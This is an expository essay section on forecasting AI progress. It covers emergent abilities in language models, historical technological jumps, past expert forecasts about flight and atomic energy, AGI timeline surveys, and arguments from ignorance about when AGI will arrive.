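### Jumps that remain under a finer score

Later experiments found jumps that better scoring does not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models on two sets of multiple-choice questions throughout training. They scored the answers as right or wrong, by the probability the model gave to the right choice, and by a standard measure of the error in its probabilities. All three scores stayed flat until the model's loss (its average error in predicting text) fell below a certain level, and then improved. This conflicts with what Schaeffer and colleagues found when they applied the same error measure to a Google model's answers to other questions.

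*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that draws on both sides. Researchers usually train one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that had not. Larger models were more often in the successful group. The two groups remained when they replaced the strict score with a continuous one, the model's error on the digit it predicted worst.

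Suppose the chance that a model succeeds is 10% at the smallest of four sizes, then 30%, 60% and 90% at the larger ones. The average over many runs rises steadily. But a laboratory that trains one model of each size will see some failures and then a success, and it will probably report a threshold. It has a 27% chance of seeing the first success at the second size, 38% at the third and 23% at the fourth. Three laboratories could therefore report three different thresholds without any of them making a mistake.

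The addition experiment had one real threshold. Models with a single layer never learned to handle the longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers. Most runs succeeded only in models larger than that. Someone who trained only a single series of models would therefore have misjudged how large a model has to be to learn the skill.

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues took finished Qwen2.5 models, scrambled the last layer and trained each one further from 80 random starts. With the right mixture of data, the runs of the model with half a billion parameters split into two groups. Some scored close to zero on multiple-choice questions because the model did not learn to give its answer in the required form, and the others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The model with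 1.5 billion parameters learned the form every time. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment because the models kept nearly everything they had already learned, and the skill that varied between runs was mostly answer formatting.

### What changes inside a model

For each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model processes, a step called attention determines how much information to take from each earlier token. A model has many attention heads, and each learns its own pattern, such as always taking information from the previous token.

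In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) linked sudden abilities to sparse attention patterns. They studied Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training. They used ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and each of the ten had a different random start. In one task, the model saw a sequence ending in 9, then the same sequence without the 9, which it had to supply. All ten models learned this at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller ones never did. The models that learned it did so at very different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

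The researchers measured the probability the model gave to the right token, which is a continuous score. It stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run, so the change took less than 1% of training.

Baherwani and colleagues then took the last checkpoint before the jump and replaced only the attention patterns of a few heads with those from the checkpoint just after it. This recovered most of the ability, which means the earlier model already had nearly everything else it needed. The repetition task required two attention patterns. One head took information from the previous token, and another found the earlier occurrence and copied what came next. Neither pattern was enough alone, which may be part of why the ability arrived all at once.

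The researchers picked the 16 heads whose replacement helped most, so some improvement was to be expected. Their experiments on artificial puzzles are more convincing, because the researchers knew the correct pattern in advance. In the hardest version of one puzzle, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads toward the correct pattern from the start, the models began to learn after about 100 steps.

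### Many small jumps, one smooth total

Language models could learn skills abruptly even though their overall error falls smoothly. Michaud and colleagues proposed that a model learns a huge number of separate skills, each in its own small jump, and that these jumps add up to a smooth decline in the total error. Baherwani and colleagues regard their own results as support for this view.

In a simple version, skills are ranked by how often a model needs them to predict text, and the need for the k-th skill is assumed to be proportional to 1/k². A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors when it needs any of the others, and the sum of 1/k² over those remaining skills is approximately 1/n. Learning ten times as many skills therefore leaves about a tenth of the error. On logarithmic scales, this relationship is a straight line, similar to the one researchers find when they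 plot loss against model size. A model with 100 skills reduces its remaining error by only about 1% when it learns the next one. A user who needed that skill would notice the jump even though it is too small to stand out in the total error.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, before most of the work on emergence. A developer can predict the loss of a much larger model quite precisely and still not know what the model will be able to do. They compare loss to the average weather of a season, and specific abilities to the weather on a given day. They also think the contrast affects how companies behave, since predictable loss makes it safer to invest in a larger model, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee the harm the model might do.

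Even a very small model can change in a way that its ordinary loss curve doesn't show. Hong and Hong (2025) found this in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, where they trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Counts of real and invented words changed distinctly early in training, when the model began writing words instead of fragments.

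People often mention grokking together with the abrupt learning that Baherwani and colleagues describe, but it is a different kind of delayed jump. In the original grokking experiments, small networks learned a kind of clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. The networks first memorized the answers to the training problems while still guessing on new ones. Much later, they suddenly began to get new problems right. The training error was already close to zero when this jump came, whereas in abrupt learning the training error itself drops. A developer who watched only the training error would therefore get no warning when a network grokked.

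### Model size, training time and the calendar

None of this evidence directly measures sudden change over the years, which is what a timeline depends on. GPT-3's arithmetic jumped with model size, and training the 175-billion-parameter model took about 13 times as much computing as training the next smaller one. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 13-fold increase takes roughly 14 months. If developers had released each size at that pace, the scores of 8% and 80% would have come more than a year apart, perhaps with other models in between. OpenAI instead published the results for every size in one paper, so the public saw all of them on the same day.

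A forecaster who worries that abilities jump as models get larger can ask for tests at more model sizes, with finer scores and several runs at each size. These tests won't show when an ability will arrive, because that also depends on how large a model the ability needs and when somebody will train one. Wei and colleagues stress that the required size isn't fixed. Better training data can reduce it. One early study found that teaching models to follow instructions helped only at around 100 billion parameters, but soon afterward another team got the same behavior from much smaller models of a different design.

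Jumps during training matter more for safety tests than for timelines. If a training run lasted 100 days, a change that took 0.7% of it would be over in about 17 hours. A developer who tested the model once a week could find an ability that had been absent the week before. This would hardly affect a forecast in years, since the ability would arrive during that run either way. But if, by chance, the run ends without the ability, the developer may have to wait for the next model, and two companies with equally good methods could gain the ability one model generation apart.

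Abilities can also appear suddenly when no model has changed. Ganguli and colleagues note that developers may not know about an ability until someone happens to type in the right request. Wei and colleagues give the example of asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step, which improved answers to math problems only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Such a model had this potential before anyone thought of the technique, so tests without it would have underestimated the model, and the discovery would have looked like a sudden improvement.

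It is unclear how far the experiments with repeated runs apply to the strongest models of 2026. They used small models and simple tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues say that larger models and more sophisticated abilities remain an open question. Larger models usually learned the tasks more reliably, though on a counting task Zhao and colleagues found some ranges in which wider models did worse. But people will ask larger models to do harder tasks, and the models may be as erratic on those as the small ones were on easy tasks. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress concerns frontier models, but an index that combines many tests can rise smoothly while individual abilities jump.

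How predictable AGI is depends a lot on whether its definition is more like a total or more like a single ability. Suppose AGI requires 100 abilities, each arriving independently and at random after five years on average. Half of them will be there after about 3.4 years, give or take six months, but the complete set takes about 26 years, give or take more than six. Real abilities would not be independent, and one breakthrough could bring many of them at once, which would make even the halfway point harder to predict. Still, smooth averages are of some use to a forecaster who defines AGI as the ability to do "most tasks". They are of little use if the definition requires "every task", because the date then depends on the last few abilities to arrive.

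## How often technology has jumped and what forecasters said beforehand

Language models have a short history, so people who want to know how often progress jumps also look at older technologies. The most thorough study is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts. It covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. The researchers found 88 jumps that each equaled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead.

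### Measuring a jump

The researchers extended each trend from the last known record and counted how many years early the next record came. Suppose the best machine five years ago could do 600 units of work, the record had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine does 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the machine is 95 years early.

AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend looked clear enough, judged by eye, for the jump to stand out from any plausible continuation of it. Only 20 of the 88 jumps were robust, and 14 of those were also large. The 14 came from ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends.

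| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
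| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

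The size of a jump depends heavily on the shape of the trend before it. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. If explosives had been improving by a constant percentage each year, a rough calculation suggests the bomb came 5,600 years ahead of the trend, which is not far from the study's figure. If they had been improving by a constant amount, it came 3 million years ahead. The bomb was a jump under either assumption, but the *Great Eastern* is a less certain case. The researchers compared the ship with British warships, whose size had been growing faster and faster, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

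Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress can also leave out very large ones in a fast-moving field. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a ten-year jump would be a ten-billion-fold increase. A sudden 10,000-fold increase would count as only four years and wouldn't make the study's list. The study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, contain no jump of ten years or more. One chess result from 2008 was four years ahead of the trend, and a jump of that size would matter a great deal to someone trying to decide between 2028 and 2032.

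### An ocean flight and a wonder drug

The Wright brothers' first powered airplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. The fastest ocean liners averaged that by 1909, so an airplane crossing the Atlantic at that speed in 1903 would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But the Wrights' airplane couldn't fly anywhere near the necessary 1,600 miles. For the next 16 years, airplanes got faster and flew farther without affecting the record for crossing the ocean. Then in 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liner. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, attributes the jump to airplanes reaching the necessary range, which let many years of gains in speed affect the record at once. Grace thinks people could have predicted a similar jump in 1957, because rockets were improving faster than airplanes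 and could not cross an ocean at all without going extremely fast.

Penicillin was a famous breakthrough, but researchers did not find the jump they expected in progress against syphilis, one of the drug's main early uses. Syphilis deaths in the United States did fall steeply around the time it was introduced, but the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using it widely, and no year was more than ten years ahead of the trend. Doctors already had a drug that worked nearly as well for patients who took it, though penicillin was much less unpleasant, so more patients got treated. The older drug had been a great improvement on mercury and on deliberately infecting patients with malaria.

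Some of the jumps on the list, however, did little good. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages of more than 1,400 words, and it worked for only about a month. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as a ship's size, and 0.7 in the others. Builders can push one feature far ahead more easily if they are willing to sacrifice the rest. A jump on a single AI benchmark could likewise be a narrow gain of little use.

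Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. There are also exceptions. After the tallest pyramid, people built nothing taller for nearly four thousand years.

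### From examples to a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. The researchers chose these trends because they suspected they would find jumps, and they paid outsiders for suggestions. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper limit on how often technologies jump. The figures come to about one large and robust jump per thousand years of any given trend.

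The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample by starting from a Wikipedia list of technologies, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. After reading briefly about 50 of them, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps, or 24% of the sample, looked big. Sempere guessed that a stricter study would confirm a third of those 12, leaving 4 in 50, or 8%.

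AI Impacts had already studied seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had probably made a big jump, and had confirmed three, which provides a small check on that guess. If the same proportion held for all twelve technologies Sempere put in that group, about five would have made a big jump, or 10% of the sample. But seven cases are very few, and AI Impacts had picked them because they looked promising. Sempere's full sample also probably contains too many jumps, because Wikipedia's editors had reason to list inventions that changed something.

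Among the technologies that made a big jump, the average wait was 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. Sempere left out printing, which jumped much earlier. This average implies roughly a 1% chance a year for a technology that will jump at some point, and 0.1% a year for one picked at random. For AI, Sempere used general forecasting experience to raise the chance of ever having a large jump to 30% and the yearly rate to 2%. These figures give AI about a 5% chance of a century-sized jump in a given decade, compared with 1% for an average technology, and the difference comes entirely from Sempere's judgment about AI.

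All these counts use the complete historical record, which is available only in hindsight. One critic of such studies asked whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs or for Tokugawa Japan. Several people at the front of their fields are famous for dismissing what they or their colleagues were about to achieve, even though they should have had a much better view of progress than the Aztecs or the Japanese had of ships.

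### Experts who thought it was far off

In the summer of 1901 the Wright brothers tested a glider in North Carolina that broke the distance record but produced much less lift than they had calculated. They went home doubting they would continue. According to Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur later wrote that he had predicted at the time that people would fly one day, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". Orville remembered a stronger remark, that it would not happen within a thousand years. In a third version, from Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)*, Wilbur admits he told Orville it would take fifty years.

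"Fifty years" and "not within our lifetime" are roughly consistent, since Wilbur was 34. The thousand years is probably Orville's exaggeration. All three versions are memories of a private remark, from people who already knew that the brothers had flown. But the forecast was badly wrong in every version, since the brothers flew in December 1903, a little over two years after the remark.

The *New York Times* was even further off. On October 9, 1903, two days after the scientist Samuel Langley's flying machine failed, it predicted in an editorial that a working one would take one million to ten million years. If Anyone Builds It reprints the reasoning. The writer supposed that evolution might need a thousand years to make a good flier out of a bird with rudimentary wings, or ten thousand if the bird started with none, and concluded that mathematicians and mechanics would need far longer. The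 Wrights flew 69 days later. The writer was partly joking and was no expert on flight, so the editorial is weak evidence about what experts can foresee, but it shows how a calculation based on a bad comparison can give a precise-looking answer.

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, is supposed to have dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933. Newspapers reported the speech in different words. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a version in which Rutherford applied the word to anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". His claim was correct. He was discussing the newest method, firing protons at atoms in an accelerator. Each hit on a lithium atom released 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit anything. With protons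 of one million electron volts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as it released.

Rutherford also saw where a better method might come from. In a lecture in January 1936, he said that slow neutrons were remarkably good at transforming atoms and would open up new possibilities if someone could produce them cheaply in large numbers. A chain reaction does almost exactly this. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) summarizes the historian John Jenkin's view that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played down atomic energy to delay it, which would mean the moonshine remark wasn't an honest forecast. Rutherford's private warning to a British defense official around 1930 that the subject might one day matter to the country's security gives this view some support.

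In 1939, three years before Enrico Fermi built the first reactor, Leo Szilard wanted physicists to keep secret the possibility of a chain reaction in uranium. Fermi's reaction was "Nuts!", according to Szilard (1968), *Reminiscences*. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Writers often report this as Fermi being 90% sure that a chain reaction was impossible, so his case also looks different in the original account.

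A 10% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens. Fermi had already raised the possibility at a meeting in Washington, and soon set up an experiment to look for the neutrons that a chain reaction would need. On March 3, Szilard and Walter Zinn found them. It would be fairer to say that Fermi gave low odds, took them seriously enough to investigate and changed his mind when the evidence came in. (The conversation survives only in the memory of Szilard, who was on the other side of the argument.)

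Szilard is a better example of an insider's mistake than Fermi, because he gave up on the chain reaction only weeks before learning that it would probably work. He had believed in the idea since 1933, longer than anyone else, and had applied for a patent on it. After his experiments failed, he wrote to the British Admiralty on December 21, 1938, to withdraw the patent. That same month, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Szilard heard the news in January and sent a telegram to cancel his letter.

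The warning to President Roosevelt in August 1939, which Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed, gave no date for an atomic bomb. It called a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium "almost certain" to be achievable "in the immediate future", but treated a bomb as much less certain. The first reactor ran a little over three years later, in December 1942. Because Szilard had done the calculations for a chain reaction, he could make a useful forecast about it, even though he couldn't date the bomb.

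### Experts who thought it was near

The pioneers of AI made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had helped to write one of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and two years later Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Simon and Minsky knew the field as well as anyone. Wilbur Wright made his forecast after a bad summer, and Simon made his chess forecast soon after a great success, so their moods may have influenced these forecasts as much as the state of the technology did.

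In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who was presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022 a laboratory in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel. But the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the reaction produced. Rutherford had raised the same objection to the accelerator, where the shortfall was much larger. No fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid yet.

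In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo began offering the public driverless rides in Phoenix in October 2020, while Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, with a few cars in one city. Driverless taxis therefore existed by the year Musk had named, but in far smaller numbers than he predicted. Calling the forecasts for self-driving cars a complete failure confuses the first working service with widespread use.

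Some near-term dates predicted for AI have also passed. In July 2020 Musk said AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. He also wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed. Other forecasts have moved later and then earlier again, as the AI Futures Project's did in 2025 and 2026.

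### Which mistakes people remember

The stories about Wright and Fermi come from the history of inventions that worked. The bad forecasts in that history are mostly too pessimistic, because a forecast can't be too pessimistic about something that never arrives. Looking instead at things people still don't have, such as fusion power, would turn up only forecasts that were too optimistic, so you can't tell from either group which mistake is more common.

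Even well-calibrated forecasters would make many forecasts that look foolish in hindsight. Suppose 1,000 experts each study a different technology, and each correctly gives it an even chance of arriving within fifty years, with the same chance each year if it hasn't already arrived. About 67 of the technologies will arrive within five years. A book about great inventions could quote those 67 experts as examples of bad forecasting and leave out the other 933, who made the same forecast for equally good reasons.

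Collecting everything experts said about one technology would be fairer. Badash and colleagues come close to this for atomic energy, with forecasts from four decades, some of which follow.

| Year | Forecaster | View of atomic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Henry Bolton, chemist | Wondered whether radium was about to provide lamps that never need fuel |
| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky, mineralogist | Certain to come, perhaps soon and perhaps in a century |
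| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane, biochemist | Will come, but after travel to the moon |
| 1934 | Lev Landau, physicist | Possible as soon as someone finds a reaction in which neutrons release more neutrons |
| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie, physicist | Scientists will learn to set off explosive chain reactions |
| 1936 | Niels Bohr, physicist | Seems more remote the more physicists learn |

The first nuclear reactor ran in 1942, 27 years before anyone landed on the moon. Haldane and Bohr were too pessimistic, and Bolton was too hopeful. Vernadsky was right, but he gave such a wide range that he could hardly have been wrong. Landau gave the most useful answer. He described the discovery that would change the outlook, without giving a date, and it was made four years later.

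Badash and colleagues also note that the forty-year debate contained almost no speculation about splitting heavy atoms, the process that eventually made atomic energy practical. But atomic energy is only one technology, and one that worked. Nobody has done a similar study of a broad sample of technologies that includes the failures. The record therefore shows that leading experts can be wrong by decades in either direction, and that something can be two or three years away when nobody knows how to do it, but not how often these things happen. We would need to know that to support the more general lesson Yudkowsky draws from the Wright and Fermi cases.

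### Forecasts about AI

AI forecasters have answered the same questions repeatedly without knowing the results. In 2021, the community on the forecasting website Metaculus expected the first general AI in 2049. Its estimate moved to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to If Anyone Builds It, so the expected wait fell from 28 years to 10 in two years. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues put the site's AGI estimates at about five years from 2025, even for versions of the question that require skill with robots. That implies a date of about 2030, so the estimate kept moving earlier, but much more slowly.

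The forecasters' date for AGI moved earlier three times in a row. If they had learned only that AGI had not arrived yet, the date should have moved later, so they must have been reacting to what AI could do. It is harder to say whether they reacted too slowly. If a forecast takes full account of the news, nobody should be able to guess which way it will move next, but three moves in the same direction are weak evidence of a slow reaction because they happen by chance one time in four. Sarma and colleagues find the trend more convincing because expert surveys and models based on computing power also moved earlier. These add some support, but they are not fully independent because the people behind them follow the same news and read each other's forecasts.

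A forecast whose outcome is known is better evidence. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The result favors the specialists by almost four to one on this question, although superforecasters often do better than specialists elsewhere.

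One surprise of this size proves little on its own. Events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43, and people quote this forecast because it failed. It carries more weight alongside Todd's finding that almost everyone underestimated AI progress in the 18 months up to 2026. Together they give reason to suspect that forecasts of AI abilities from the early 2020s were too cautious. They don't justify taking a few years off every forecast made today, because forecasters have seen the same misses and may already have corrected for them, or even overcorrected. Nobody can check this for AGI because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, no AGI forecasts have resolved.

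A more basic problem with surveys of AI researchers is that the answers can depend on how the question is asked. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading conferences. They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 44 years away. They asked others the same about every *occupation*, and the median was 121 years. The second group also had to first date the automation of four particular jobs and then name a job that would be automated especially late, which may have pushed them toward later dates for the whole economy.

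The gap remained large in later surveys. In the 2022 survey the two medians were 2060 and 2164, and a year later, after the release of ChatGPT, they were 2047 and 2116. The first date had moved 13 years earlier and the second 48. Sarma and colleagues report that different ways of asking about the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the first date moved in that year. The 2016 answer of 44 years also works out to 2060, so the median for tasks had hardly changed in the six years before it fell, despite GPT-3 and other advances. Respondents seem to have given a round number until something dramatic happened, rather than carefully tracking progress.

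We can now check some of the surveys' forecasts. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do so by the end of 2022. They expected AI to do a retail salesperson's job by 2031. They thought mathematical research at the level of the top journals was more than forty years away, though that was a harder task than proving a single known conjecture, because the AI also had to choose the theorems. Even so, few of them can have expected an AI to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis ten years later, while people still work in shops, so they got the order of the milestones wrong as well as the dates.

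Mathematicians have made the same mistake about their own problems. Around 1920 David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of the age, compared three unsolved problems in a lecture that Carl Ludwig Siegel attended and later described. Hilbert hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He thought the youngest people in the room might see Fermat's Last Theorem proved, but that nobody there would live to see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental (that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). Mathematicians proved that 2 to the √2 is transcendental about ten years later, and they proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. The Riemann hypothesis, which Hilbert had expected to be solved first, remained unsolved until November 2026.

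## Arguments from ignorance for a late date and for an early one

An argument from ignorance treats a gap in what people know as a fact about the world. People conclude that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or that it is true because nobody has shown it to be false. Both forms are common in forecasts of AGI. Some people expect AGI late because nobody knows how to build it, and others expect it soon because nobody can rule that out.

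### When missing evidence counts

A lack of evidence for something can be good evidence against it if a search would probably have found some. Someone who looks into a garage and sees no car can be sure that no car is there, but someone who sees no mouse has learned very little. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about AI and forecasting, gives a medical example in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, doctors told worried people that there was no evidence it could spread between humans. That was true because nobody had studied it, and it would have been true however easily the virus spread, so it shouldn't have reassured anyone.

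Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on this. It is simplest with odds, where a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing.

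Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and then learns that experts see no path to it. Assume experts would see no path 95% of the time if AGI is more than five years away, and 80% of the time if it is closer, because the last steps are hard to recognize in advance. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84, and the forecast falls only to 17%. If experts would miss the path in just 20% of the near cases, the same news would cut the forecast to 5%.

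| How often experts would see no path if AGI were under five years away | Forecast if they see no path | Forecast if they see one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 17% | 50% |
| 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% |

In the middle column, the experts are equally ignorant in every row. The forecasts differ because the last steps toward AGI would be more visible in some rows than in others, and the forecaster needs evidence other than the experts' ignorance to judge how visible they would be.

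### Not seeing how to do it

In 2017 Yudkowsky described three reasons that prominent AI researchers gave for thinking AGI was decades away. They didn't know how to build it, they found it exhausting to get anything impressive out of existing methods, and they kept seeing existing systems make stupid mistakes.

The argument for a late date has two premises, that experts don't see how to build AGI and that they would see it if AGI were near. Yudkowsky denies the second premise. Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi were both pessimistic within about three years of their own successes. Yudkowsky thinks "fifty years" usually expresses a feeling of not knowing how to do something, and that this feeling is much the same fifty years before an invention as it is two years before. If so, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the feeling is little evidence of a long wait. It isn't evidence of a short wait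 either, since, as Yudkowsky points out, people also said "fifty years" when the wait really was that long.

He adds that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. Fermi knew how to build the first reactor three months before it ran. A physicist outside the project could still have thought a reactor was fifty years away on the day the first one started.

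The argument is therefore stronger for some people than for others. Suppose someone at the center of the leading laboratory gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving within a year, and if it were going to arrive, would fail to see it coming only 10% of the time. If that person sees no path, their estimate should fall to about 0.4%. An outsider who sees no path has learned much less, especially when companies keep their best results secret. Yudkowsky more or less accepts this, since he allows that people can sometimes forecast a year or two ahead. But an insider's view of the next year can't support a claim about the next thirty years.

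### Hard work and silly mistakes

The second argument has a stated premise, that experts need months of painstaking work to get anything impressive out of present methods, and an unstated one, that AGI is far harder and so must need decades of such work. Yudkowsky replies that researchers will have better tools. He asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go before a single computer science graduate with today's tools could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks at that time. The most common answer was five. Researchers at the frontier don't notice their work getting easier, because nobody pays them to do what has become easy, so they would probably find their work hard whether AGI was near or far.

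This answers the argument but gives no reason to expect AGI soon. The five-year figure is for how long a feat takes to become easy after someone first manages it, and that first success could take much longer.

The argument from silly mistakes assumes that abilities arrive together, so that a system which fails at something a child can do must be far from AGI overall. But one reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that if AGI needs three abilities, and engineers reach the human level in them one at a time, the first two will probably be well beyond that level by the time they get to the third. The last version before AGI may therefore still be hopeless at the third.

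In his own treatment of this argument, Yudkowsky thought that an AI would seem smart in conversation only once it was already AGI. ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation to many people in 2022, and by most definitions it wasn't AGI. That sign came earlier than he expected, which is some evidence that progress toward AGI is easier to see than he thought.

Yudkowsky also had a test for people who were confident that AGI was far off. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One picked a high score on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then getting 50 to 60% right, and the researcher was fairly confident that they wouldn't reach 80 or 90%. Soon afterward,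 a new method reached 70%. Yudkowsky concluded that people who struggle to say what is impossible in two years have no model that could rule out AGI for decades.

The test is less decisive than it looks, because people can reasonably be much surer that some obstacle will remain than that any particular one will. Suppose ten obstacles stand between present systems and AGI, and each has a 70% chance of being overcome within two years. A researcher who knew this couldn't name any obstacle that was sure to remain, but could be 97% confident that at least one would, because 0.7 to the tenth power is about 0.03. The 97% figure assumes that the obstacles are overcome independently, whereas one general advance might remove several at once. The researcher would also need some way of knowing that there were ten.

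### A new paradigm

Another popular argument is that large language models can't become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm (a new basic approach to building AI), and that a new paradigm must be a long way off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander accepts the first two claims for the sake of argument but disputes the third.

The length of the wait depends on how new the paradigm has to be. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, but not from language models. Gary Marcus, another prominent critic of language models, expects a combination of deep learning and something else. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010. Using Lindy's law, he gives a 25% chance that an advance as big as either of these will come within three to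 five years. People who think language models are enough expect AGI in about the same time.

Alexander also doubts that a new method would take long to mature. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centers now exist. He expects that if language models stopped improving, companies would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, and then progress would resume.

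Alexander is right that needing a new paradigm doesn't by itself make AGI distant. Byrnes rejects language models as a route to superintelligence, yet thinks the change will probably start in 5 to 25 years. But AGI may require more than one new paradigm as important as the transformer. Suppose such shifts arrive at a steady average rate, with a 25% chance of at least one in the next four years. If AGI needs two of them, one after the other, the chance of getting both in that time is about 3%. Nobody knows whether AGI needs zero, one or five, and the companies' existing proposals may not include one that works. Alexander's "few months", like the "long way off" it replaces, is a guess about how hard the problem is.

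### Cowen and the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen made a more general appeal to ignorance in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, published in March 2023. He argued that nearly everyone alive has lived through a period without truly radical technological change. In passages that Alexander quotes, Cowen added that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. He called human extinction a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine, and thought people should go ahead with AI.

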